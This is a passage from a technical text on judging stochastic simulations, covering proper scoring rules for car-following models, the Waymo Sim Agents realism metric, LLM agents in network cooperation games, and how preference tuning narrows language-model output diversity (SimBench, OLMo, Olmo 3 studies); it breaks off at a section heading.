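A driver's action changes the next situation, whereas a survey answer doesn't change the next question. If a simulated driver brakes late, the gap to the car ahead shrinks, and the policy then has to respond to a situation the real driver never faced. The test should therefore evaluate the distribution over whole trajectories. Each ensemble member is one complete simulated run, and the observation is the recorded drive.

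Small errors accumulate along a run. An acceleration that is 0.1 m/s² too high puts a car 3.2 meters too far ahead after 8 seconds. Errors can also take the policy into situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where its next action is likely to be worse. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) describes this as a standard problem for policies that learn by imitating recorded drives. A policy can therefore choose realistic single actions in recorded situations and still produce unrealistic runs.

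Each situation also usually has only one recorded human continuation, and several common ways of comparing many runs with that recording give the best scores to policies that vary too much or too little.

### Three faulty ways to fit a car-following model

A car-following model computes a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Stochastic versions add random variation because a driver doesn't always react the same way. To fit such a model, engineers run it many times behind a recorded lead car, compare the simulated gaps with the real follower's, and choose the parameters that give the lowest error. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three measures of this error and shows that none is a strictly proper score.

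One option is to compute the error of each run and average the results. Let $X$ be a simulated trajectory and $y$ the recorded one, with means $\mu_M$ and $\mu_H$. Their difference is

$$X - y = (X - \mu_M) - (y - \mu_H) + (\mu_M - \mu_H).$$

The simulated and recorded variations are independent, so all products of different terms average to zero after squaring. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_M - \mu_H\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(y),$$

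where each variance is summed over all time steps. Nothing in the model affects $\operatorname{Var}(y)$. The error is lowest when the model has the right mean and no variation at all, so fitting drives the spread to zero. Using plain distances instead of squared ones doesn't help in the cases that Zhou and colleagues worked out. The average distance is the energy score without the term that gives credit for spread.

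Engineers can also average the runs first and measure the error of the mean trajectory. With unlimited runs, this gives

$$\lVert \mu_M - \mu_H\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y),$$

which doesn't contain the model's variance. A model with far too little or far too much spread gets the same error as a correct one. In the giving example, all three models score 0.083 on this measure.

The remaining option keeps only the run closest to the recording. This rewards some variation, but how much depends on the number of runs. In the giving example, with two answers per person, the narrow model does better: its closest answer is off by 0.198 on average, compared with 0.208 for the matching model. With three answers, the matching model does better, with an average error of 0.150 compared with 0.163.

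With more runs, an ensemble with too much spread can also score best, because it is more likely to contain a run that lands close to the real outcome by chance. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best-scoring spread for a single number that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It was 0.55 with two runs, 0.95 with five and 1.275 with twenty, and it approaches 1.73 as the number of runs grows. For trajectories with 1,200 time steps, the limit is almost exactly 1, but no practical number of runs comes near it, and the best-scoring spread more than doubled between 10 and 2,000 runs. The energy score, computed with the correction for small ensembles, is best at a standard deviation of 1 for any number of runs.

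### Minimum displacement error

Motion-prediction researchers often use the closest-run error, which they call the minimum average displacement error, or minADE. They measure the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at every time step, average it over the run, and report the lowest average among all runs. Values from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier simulator whose developers used 15 runs, while the challenge uses 32. In a scene with several cars, picking the best run for each car separately can combine movements that never occurred in the same run. The joint version in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, evaluates all the cars' movements together.

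In the challenge's results, the choice of error measure changed which of two policies scored better. One policy, based on the prediction model Wayformer, repeated a single most likely path 32 times. The other, MVTE, had the highest realism score of any entry, and its runs differed from one another. The Wayformer policy had the lower average displacement error, at 2.50 meters to MVTE's 3.86, but MVTE had the lower minimum error (minADE), at 1.67 meters to 2.50, because its varied runs gave it more chances of a close match.

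### Synthetic drives and 11 real drivers

Zhou and colleagues checked the theory on a car-following model that adds random noise to the acceleration. They generated artificial recordings with a noise intensity of 0.47 and tried to recover that value, using 500 runs per evaluation. They then fitted the same model to real drivers. A fitted model's 90% band should contain about 90% of the gaps in a drive that wasn't used for fitting.

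| Fitting criterion | Median noise estimate (true value 0.47) | Real gaps inside the 90% band | Model's standard deviation / drivers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the runs | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Error of the mean run | 0.28 | 1.7% | 0.02 |
| Error of the closest run | 0.19 | 34.4% | 0.56 |
| Energy score | 0.38 | 42.1% | 0.74 |

The estimates based on the error of the mean run varied widely, as expected, because that error contains no information about spread. The closest-run estimate rose from 0.13 with 20 runs to 0.24 with 2,000. The energy score's estimate was also too low, but mostly because each fit used only one recording. With 2 to 12 recordings per fit, the median estimate was between 0.43 and 0.47.

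A proper score doesn't guarantee the best estimate of every parameter. When Zhou and colleagues fitted all parameters together, the energy score gave the estimate closest to the true noise intensity. But it did worse than the error of the mean run in a second model, where the time gap that drivers try to keep varies at random. Widening the range of time gaps in that model also raises the average gap, so the mean run carries information about the spread. If a model's formula gives the exact probability of each next state, maximum likelihood is better than any of these criteria. It recovered a noise intensity of 0.468, although the other parameters were fixed at their true values in this test.

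The real data came from 109 recorded drives by 11 people, who each followed an automated car through the same sequence of speeds up to 12 times. Such repetition is rare and valuable because it shows what human drivers did next in several instances of almost the same situation. Zhou and colleagues held out each drive in turn and predicted it with a model fitted to other data.

The energy score did best on every measure, but its bands still contained far too few of the observations. The bands were too narrow, but that explains only part of the shortfall. If a normal distribution had the right center and a standard deviation 74% of the correct value, about 78% of the observations would still fall inside the band. Much of the remaining shortfall must come from bands in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that adjusting the noise can't repair errors in the model's underlying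 driving rule.

The model's disturbances also faded too quickly. The unexplained part of real drivers' acceleration had a correlation of 0.57 with its value five seconds earlier, compared with 0.22 in the model. A driver who is following too closely tends to keep doing so for a while, but noise redrawn at every step mostly cancels out.

Stable differences between drivers made up 75% of the remaining variance, and variation within the same driver made up 25%. A simulator that gives every car the same parameters and adds noise would therefore get the source of the variation wrong even if it matched the total. A survey simulation has the same problem when its personas have no settled opinions.

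### How the Waymo challenge scores a policy

Car-following involves two cars in one lane. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, run by the self-driving company Waymo, is a public benchmark for whole traffic scenes. Montali and colleagues define realistic agents as ones that match the actual distribution of scenarios in real driving. The evaluation works as follows:

1. The policy receives a map, the traffic signals and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
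2. It simulates the next 8 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, with every road user responding to the simulated positions of the others. It does this 32 times.
3. The evaluation software reduces each run to nine features. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three describe interactions (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision happened), and two describe the road (distance to its edge, and whether the road user left it).
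4. For each road user and feature, the software sorts the simulated values into a histogram, with 0.1 added to every bin so that none is empty. For features that change during a run, all 80 time steps go into the same histogram, as *ECoSim* (2026) also sets out.
5. At each time step $t$, the software looks up the share $p_t$ of simulated values in the bin that contains the recorded value. The likelihood of the recorded drive for that feature is
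$$m = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big),$$
where $T$ is the number of steps with valid data.
6. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods over features and scenarios.

In the 2025 version, collisions and leaving the road have a weight of 0.25 each. Distance to the nearest object and time to collision have 0.10 each, and the other features, including a new one for running red lights, have 0.05 each. Waymo changes the metric, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable. A policy that keeps every road user at its last speed and heading scored 0.287 under the original metric and 0.399 under the 2025 one, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

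In the original results, Wayformer scored better when it sampled 32 different runs (0.421) than when all 32 were identical (0.338). Errors also accumulated more when the policy fed its own predictions back more often. With identical runs, it scored 0.575 when it made a new plan twice a second, but only 0.338 when it did so ten times a second.

Copying the recorded drive 32 times scores 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for the original metric. The score is below 1 because a car's speed changes during the drive, so even a perfect copy spreads its values over several bins.

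### What the realism score leaves out

Montali and colleagues pooled the time steps so that a policy wouldn't have to brake at the same moment as the real driver. But pooling discards the order of events and mixes variation within a run with variation between runs. Suppose a real car drives at 5 m/s for four seconds and then at 10 m/s for four seconds. One policy does exactly this in every run. A second reverses the order in every run. A third drives at 5 m/s throughout half of its runs and at 10 m/s throughout the other half. All three have the same speed histogram and a speed likelihood of about 0.5. Acceleration would distinguish them only around the moment when the speed changes, and it has a weight of just 0.05.

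A rank histogram with the distance covered as the pre-rank could reveal the third policy's flaw. The real car covers 60 meters, while the third policy's runs cover 40 or 80, so the observation would always rank near the middle. Over many scenarios, this would produce the dome shape of an over-dispersed ensemble.

Scoring features separately has the same weakness as testing survey questions one at a time. A policy may have the right distribution of speeds and the right distribution of distances to pedestrians, yet drive fast when pedestrians are close. Separate scores can also miss failures of coordination between road users. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, and each goes first half of the time. If a policy decides for each car independently, both will go in a quarter of the runs and both will wait in another quarter. The collision feature can detect the runs where both go, but the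 runs where both wait may barely lower the score, because each car still waits half of the time, as it should.

The average over scenarios is also a problem because it uses likelihoods rather than their logarithms, which makes it a form of the improper linear score. For a single car in a situation where 10% of drivers leave the road, a policy that never leaves the road averages about 0.90 on that feature, while a policy that matches the drivers averages 0.82. Several entries in the 2023 challenge searched for runs without collisions, which Montali and colleagues describe as trimming the tail of the distribution, since real drivers sometimes collide.

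Rare events also produce few counts. Suppose a real driver leaves the road, and one policy does so in 3% of its runs while another does so in 1%. The 3% policy should score higher. But with 32 runs each, there is a 12% chance that the 1% policy leaves the road more often, and a 37% chance of a tie. This luck should average out over the roughly 44,500 test scenarios, but it can easily reverse a ranking based on a few dozen rare events.

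Pooling over scenarios would increase the counts but add another source of ranking errors. In long simulations, cars enter and leave, so the evaluation can't pair each simulated car with a recorded one. Earlier work therefore compared simulated features with histograms for an entire dataset. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, argue that this gives trivial policies misleadingly high scores and penalizes realistic fast traffic, because slow scenes dominate the data. They instead compare each simulated segment with the most similar recorded scenes. The resulting scores correlated at 0.83 with the standard short-run metric, compared with 0.74 for existing approaches.

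Errors in the recordings also affect the score. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene where sensor noise makes the real car appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy that stayed on the road in every run scored much lower than one that sometimes left it. Such cases made up about 6% of the validation scenarios. The score also covers only some road users, mainly those with long valid recordings, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds rates of abnormal events for all moving road users.

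Scores at the top of the ranking are now very close. Pei and colleagues list eight methods with 2025 scores between 0.7814 and 0.7858. Their own policy came first after they used the realism score as the reward in one stage of training. This makes the score a less independent test, because training can improve what the score measures without improving what it leaves out.

### Realism and collisions in a self-play study

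*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, compares realism with safety across three driving policies. The first learned by self-play, driving among copies of itself, with a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. Such a policy may become skilled but drive in ways that people don't, so the second version also received a penalty for departing from a small imitation model that had learned from 30 minutes of human driving. The third, SMART, learned by imitating 52 days of human driving.

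Collisions were measured both in recorded traffic, where the policy controlled one car while all others repeated their recorded movements, and in fully simulated traffic, where it controlled every car.

| Policy | Realism score | Collisions in recorded traffic | At-fault collisions in recorded traffic | Collisions in fully simulated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 0.680 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
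| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SMART | 0.755 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

SMART was the most realistic policy and had the most collisions in both settings, but it caused fewer collisions than pure self-play. The totals include collisions the policy didn't cause, because recorded cars can't react and some drive into the controlled car from behind.

A collision rate of 6.1% isn't realistic either, since the recordings contain very few collisions, but it barely lowers the realism score. If a real driver doesn't collide and the policy does in 6.1% of runs, the collision likelihood falls from about 1 to 0.94. That likelihood has a weight of 0.25, so the total falls by only 0.015, half the gap between SMART and the policy with 30 minutes of human data. Better matches on speed and distance can easily make up for that.

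Pure self-play was less realistic partly because its simulated drivers went too fast. They finished their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the version with human data, and their positions along the road were off by 13.3 meters rather than 5.6. More human data reduced collisions a little further but didn't raise the realism score above 0.725.

Anyone testing a self-driving car in believable traffic needs separate results for ordinary and rare behavior. A single score can't show whether a policy is unrealistic because it drives too fast or because it crashes too often.

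### Cooperation in a network of players

Players in a repeated game also change one another's situations. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. Each player had several neighbors in a network and chose in every round whether to cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. Two neighbors who cooperated earned 7 units each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognize the game.

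Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose a Llama 4 model for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to the human average, so its good match on that average is partly a result of the selection. But the model also reproduced how cooperation changed over the rounds, falling early and then leveling off.

Individual simulated players varied less than people in every condition. The table gives the share of rounds in which a player cooperated. Each player had four neighbors in the lattice and 2 to 16 in the uneven network.

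| Condition | Human mean | Model mean | Human standard deviation | Model standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbors | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbors | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, new neighbors each round | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, new neighbors each round | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Varying the temperature between agents gave similar results on the lattice. Only the uneven network with fixed neighbors produced a spread close to that of humans, and the network's structure may explain this. Its players have different numbers of neighbors, so even identical agents face different situations.

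Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the model with a baseline in which every player cooperates at random with the average human probability. In the uneven network with fixed neighbors, the baseline's Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.074 and the model's was 0.091. They interpreted this as a lack of human-like variety. But 0.091 equals the difference between the model's mean and the human mean, and the Wasserstein distance cannot be smaller than that difference. Here the model's fault is that it cooperates too little, and the baseline is closer because it was given the human average. The lattice with new neighbors each round is a clearer case of missing variety. The model's distance there was 0.136 and the baseline's was 0.125, but the model and human means differ by only 0.054.

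The model also responded to its neighbors differently than people did. People's probability of cooperating rose roughly linearly with the number of neighbors who had just cooperated. In the lattice with fixed neighbors, after the model had defected, it was less likely to cooperate when more of its neighbors had just cooperated. After it had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by 0.40.

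Replacing 20% of the agents with players who choose at random reduced this last error to 0.26 and brought the spread in the lattice closer to the human spread. But random players ignore their neighbors, so the mixture can look more like a human group in the original game and still react wrongly if an experimenter changes the payoffs or makes some players cooperate.

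## What preference tuning does to the distribution

Most of the language models tested so far had gone through preference tuning, and many of them gave answers that varied too little. The training objective partly explains this, because its optimal solution usually concentrates on the answers most raters prefer. Evidence on how close real models come to that solution differs between training stages and model families.

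### The optimum of reward training

The reward model in RLHF usually rests on an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, by which the rewards $r$ determine how often raters prefer response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

The language model then trains to earn high rewards while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, which is the model as it was before this stage:

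$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. DPO has the same optimum.

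Now suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B. The difference in reward is then $\log(0.7/0.3)$, and the odds of A against B at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With even starting odds and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,784 to 1, so the model gives A 99.98% of the time. A's share stays at 70% only when $\beta = 1$.

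| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states the same result for two outcomes. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, the probability of $y$ at the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to the 10th to 100th power. Sampling at a temperature of $\beta$ also raises probabilities to the power $1/\beta$, so if the two outcomes start out equally likely, training at $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as sampling from the raters' preferences at a temperature of 0.1.

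Even with $\beta = 1$, training reproduces the raters' 70% preference for A only if the starting policy gives A half the time. Training multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, so A's share at the optimum is 21% if the starting policy gives A 10% of the time, and 84% if the starting policy already matches the raters at 70%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each response with the probability that the reward model implies. They prove that standard RLHF doesn't produce such a policy in general, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

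Preference matching also differs from matching the reference behavior, because the 70% who like to receive answer A may not give it themselves.

The derivation describes the optimum that training aims for, but real training may stop well short of it. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, since the optimum itself is biased. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving $\beta$.

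### Which part of the objective is responsible

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting the collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

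The formulas mostly reconcile these positions. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. The penalty counteracts this because it contains a bonus for spread:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_0(y),$$

where $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. So the pressure to narrow comes from the reward, and a small $\beta$ leaves it almost unopposed. The objection from Slocum and colleagues is that a single coefficient controls both terms. A developer who raises $\beta$ to get more spread also ties the model more closely to the starting policy, and with it to that policy's faults.

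The proof that the penalty prevents collapse uses a very weak definition of collapse. It shows that every answer the starting policy could give keeps a probability above zero. In the example, B keeps a probability of 0.02%, so a tester who draws 100 answers has a 98% chance of seeing only A.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target distribution $\pi^*$ is itself narrow under common settings, so even a training run that works perfectly ends in collapse. People often attribute the narrowing instead to the direction of the KL divergence. They call $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ "mode-seeking" because it penalizes a model only lightly for missing some of the target's answers. The paper argues that this intuition is misleading here, because a model that can represent $\pi^*$ exactly has no reason to miss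 any of its answers. Reversing the direction of the divergence in the penalty changes the target, but the new target also tends to concentrate on one group of high-reward answers.

Their argument also covers answers with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. Suppose the starting policy gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 5% and a wrong answer 50%. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, training at $\beta = 0.1$ removes the wrong answer almost completely. A ends up with 90% and B with 10%, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ further doesn't change this ratio.

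Such imbalances can be extreme for long responses. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or the smaller OPT-1.3B, the starting policy usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other. The reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response 1,024 times less likely. When the starting policy favors one response this strongly, the reward may be too weak to change the outcome, and the less probable response practically disappears. They call this preference collapse. It is a much greater concern for free text than for single-letter survey answers.

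### Raters who favor typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* identifies a separate cause of narrowing in the raters' judgments, which the derivation so far took as given. Raters systematically favor familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias and connects to established findings in cognitive psychology. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they do so even when choosing between equally correct responses, and collecting more preference data doesn't remove the effect. A reward model that perfectly learns the raters' preferences also learns this bias.

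A simple way to include the bias is to add $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ to the reward, so that text the starting policy finds more probable earns slightly more. Writing $q(y)$ for the part of the reward that reflects quality, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, and the starting policy gives them 70% and 30% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, raters would choose the more typical answer only 52% of the time, which is hard to notice. But training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises its share from 70% to 84%, and training at $\beta = 0.01$ raises it to 99.99%. Without the bias, the shares would stay at 70% and 30%, since equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged. Typicality bias can therefore narrow the range of a model's answers on questions where nobody has a real preference.

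### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest comparison of models before and after tuning. It combines 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys from several continents, personality tests, choices between gambles, moral dilemmas, ratings of jokes and factual quizzes. One part has 7,167 cases in which the model has to predict the answers of a dataset's whole population. The other has 6,343 cases, drawn from five large surveys, about specific groups such as people aged 30 to 49.

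The score compares the model's total variation distance from the human distribution with that of a guess $U$ of equal shares for every option:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P_H, P_M)}{\text{TV}(P_H, U)}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 100, and a prediction that gives every answer an equal share scores 0. In practice, the denominator is averaged over all questions in the dataset, because the denominator for a single question would be zero if people split evenly on it.

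Of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped to 39.46 with 4,000 tokens for reasoning. The five best models did worse on specific groups than on general populations, especially on groups defined by how religious they are.

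A score of 100 isn't a realistic target, because the formula doesn't account for the noise floor. The dataset of gambles averages only 17 human answers per question. If the population is evenly split on such a question, even a model that matches it exactly would be off by about ten percentage points.

### Consensus and disagreement

Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed and calculated how much tuning changed the score for 13 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, $-\sum_y P_H(y)\log P_H(y)/\log K$ for $K$ options, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when all options are equally popular.

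Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942. A yes-or-no question reaches an entropy of 0.8 even when 76% of people give the same answer. The question that 70% of people answer with yes has an entropy of 0.88, so it falls in the range where tuning lowered the score.

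The correlation is so strong partly because it describes averages over groups of questions. A regression on individual questions, which also accounted for the dataset and the model, explained only 17% of the variation in the models' distance from people. Part of the pattern also arises because a base model that spreads its probability evenly out of ignorance will be close to people when they are divided and far from them when they agree. The advantage of base models on divisive questions therefore doesn't show that they predict disagreement well.

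Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of tuning's effect comes from lowering the entropy of the model's own distribution. Their mediation analysis multiplies two regression coefficients. Tuning lowered normalized entropy by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.60 points higher, which gives an effect of −1.74 points. The remaining effect of tuning, which they attribute to better instruction following, was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72. On this estimate, lost spread cancels about a quarter of the gain. But the analysis assumes that entropy helps equally on every question, although extra spread should help on divisive questions and hurt on the others.

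A more serious problem with the comparison is that Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read token probabilities from the base models, but asked the tuned models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. This was reasonable, because every tuned model they tried did much worse with token probabilities than with stated percentages, and many scored far below 0. But it means that the +6.46 includes any benefit of asking for percentages. The −1.74 likewise describes the entropy of stated percentages, and is weak evidence of how much variety is left in the answers a tuned model would actually give. For a simulation that samples answers, tuning probably does more harm than these figures suggest.

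The OLMo 2 models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers released a version from each stage of training. All versions after the base model produced explicit percentages.

| OLMo 2 model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion parameters | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

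The score dropped from the base model to the supervised fine-tuned model at all three sizes, although the change in elicitation may be partly responsible. DPO, the preference-tuning step, then raised the scores of the two larger models by 30 and 8.5 points and lowered the smallest model's score by 8. If preference tuning only narrowed the distribution, it would be hard to explain why the larger models became better at predicting human distributions.

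The effect of tuning varies in other families too. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6 but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's from 8.8 to −12.0. Small models often have trouble stating sensible percentages, so their drops in score may have little to do with diversity.

Tuning may also affect a model's answers on some subjects more than others. Even the best models often did worse than giving every answer an equal share on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and the funniness of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be agreeable makes it worse at reproducing the answers of people who aren't.

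The newest models in SimBench date from spring 2025. Later models still have trouble with spread, as GPT-5.4's many failures on UnpredictaBench show. But companies rarely release the base versions of such models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem preference tuning causes.

### The training stage at which diversity falls

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one base model through three kinds of post-training. The model is the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers also published the training data:

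- The Think version learned to reason before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, followed by DPO and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- The Instruct version answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through the same three stages, but its fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources.
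- The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and code to stories and contested value questions. They measured diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, so a model that expresses one idea in 16 ways scores low. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

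| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, most of the diversity loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preferences between responses. Even a model that imitates two similar teachers perfectly learns a narrow distribution. DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct model than from the Think model, but the Instruct model still had more to lose. The Instruct model's −38 is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, since it started from the already narrowed Think model. The broader data in the second round restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost.

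On story prompts, the diversity of meaning in the Think model's responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A tester who only counted distinct words would have concluded that the model had become more varied. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of its diversity. Suppressing the model's written reasoning didn't restore it.

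The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, which is surprising given the derivation. Their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the optimal policy would have no spread beyond ties. Training probably ended long before reaching that optimum, so the policy changed too little to lose much diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models solved 50–61% on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

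These results come from one small model at one sampling setting, a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. The study also compared outputs with those of the base model, not with human behavior. A base model can be more varied than people are, in which case losing some diversity would bring it closer to them. The study therefore shows where outputs become more alike, but not whether they end up under-dispersed relative to human behavior.

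### Differences between simulated individuals

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compares models with people, and its design comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. It uses five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models. In four of the pairs, the model without preference tuning had already been fine-tuned in some other way, so the comparison doesn't mix the effect of preference tuning with that of other fine-tuning.

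One task asked for the color that a person most associates with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". People had chosen from 88 colors and answered twice for each of 199 words. This makes it possible to separate real differences between people from indecision, in the same way as asking each persona a survey question twice. For each word, the measure of diversity is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac{|\Delta_{\text{within}}(s) - \Delta_{\text{between}}|}{\sqrt{2}},$$

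where $\Delta_{\text{within}}(s)$ is the difference between person $s$'s two colors and $\Delta_{\text{between}}$ is the average difference between the colors of different people. If everyone drew colors at random from one shared distribution, the two would be about equal on average, and $d$ would tend to be small. People averaged 15.82. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 participants per model with different personas, with irrelevant or scrambled text before the question, or with higher temperatures. No model came near the human value under any of these conditions, and preference tuning lowered the measure by a further 0.495 on average.

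In the other task, participants judged which of two items is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that participants held more than one concept of an item. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most AI models were well below both figures, and preference tuning lowered the probability by 0.079 on average. A few models without preference tuning reached the human level. The models also generally did not show more variety for politicians than for animals, although people differ more about politicians.

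The Gemma pair was an exception. On the color task with varied temperatures, the preference-tuned model was no less diverse than its counterpart. The usual pattern was also missing in some settings of the similarity task. Murthy and colleagues had to drop two models from the color task and one from the similarity task because too many answers were invalid, which left three complete pairs for the color task and four for the similarity task. All of these pairs used preferences from AI raters. The only model tuned on human preferences had no counterpart left to compare it with, so the study can't show whether human raters cause the same narrowing.

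### The early forum reports

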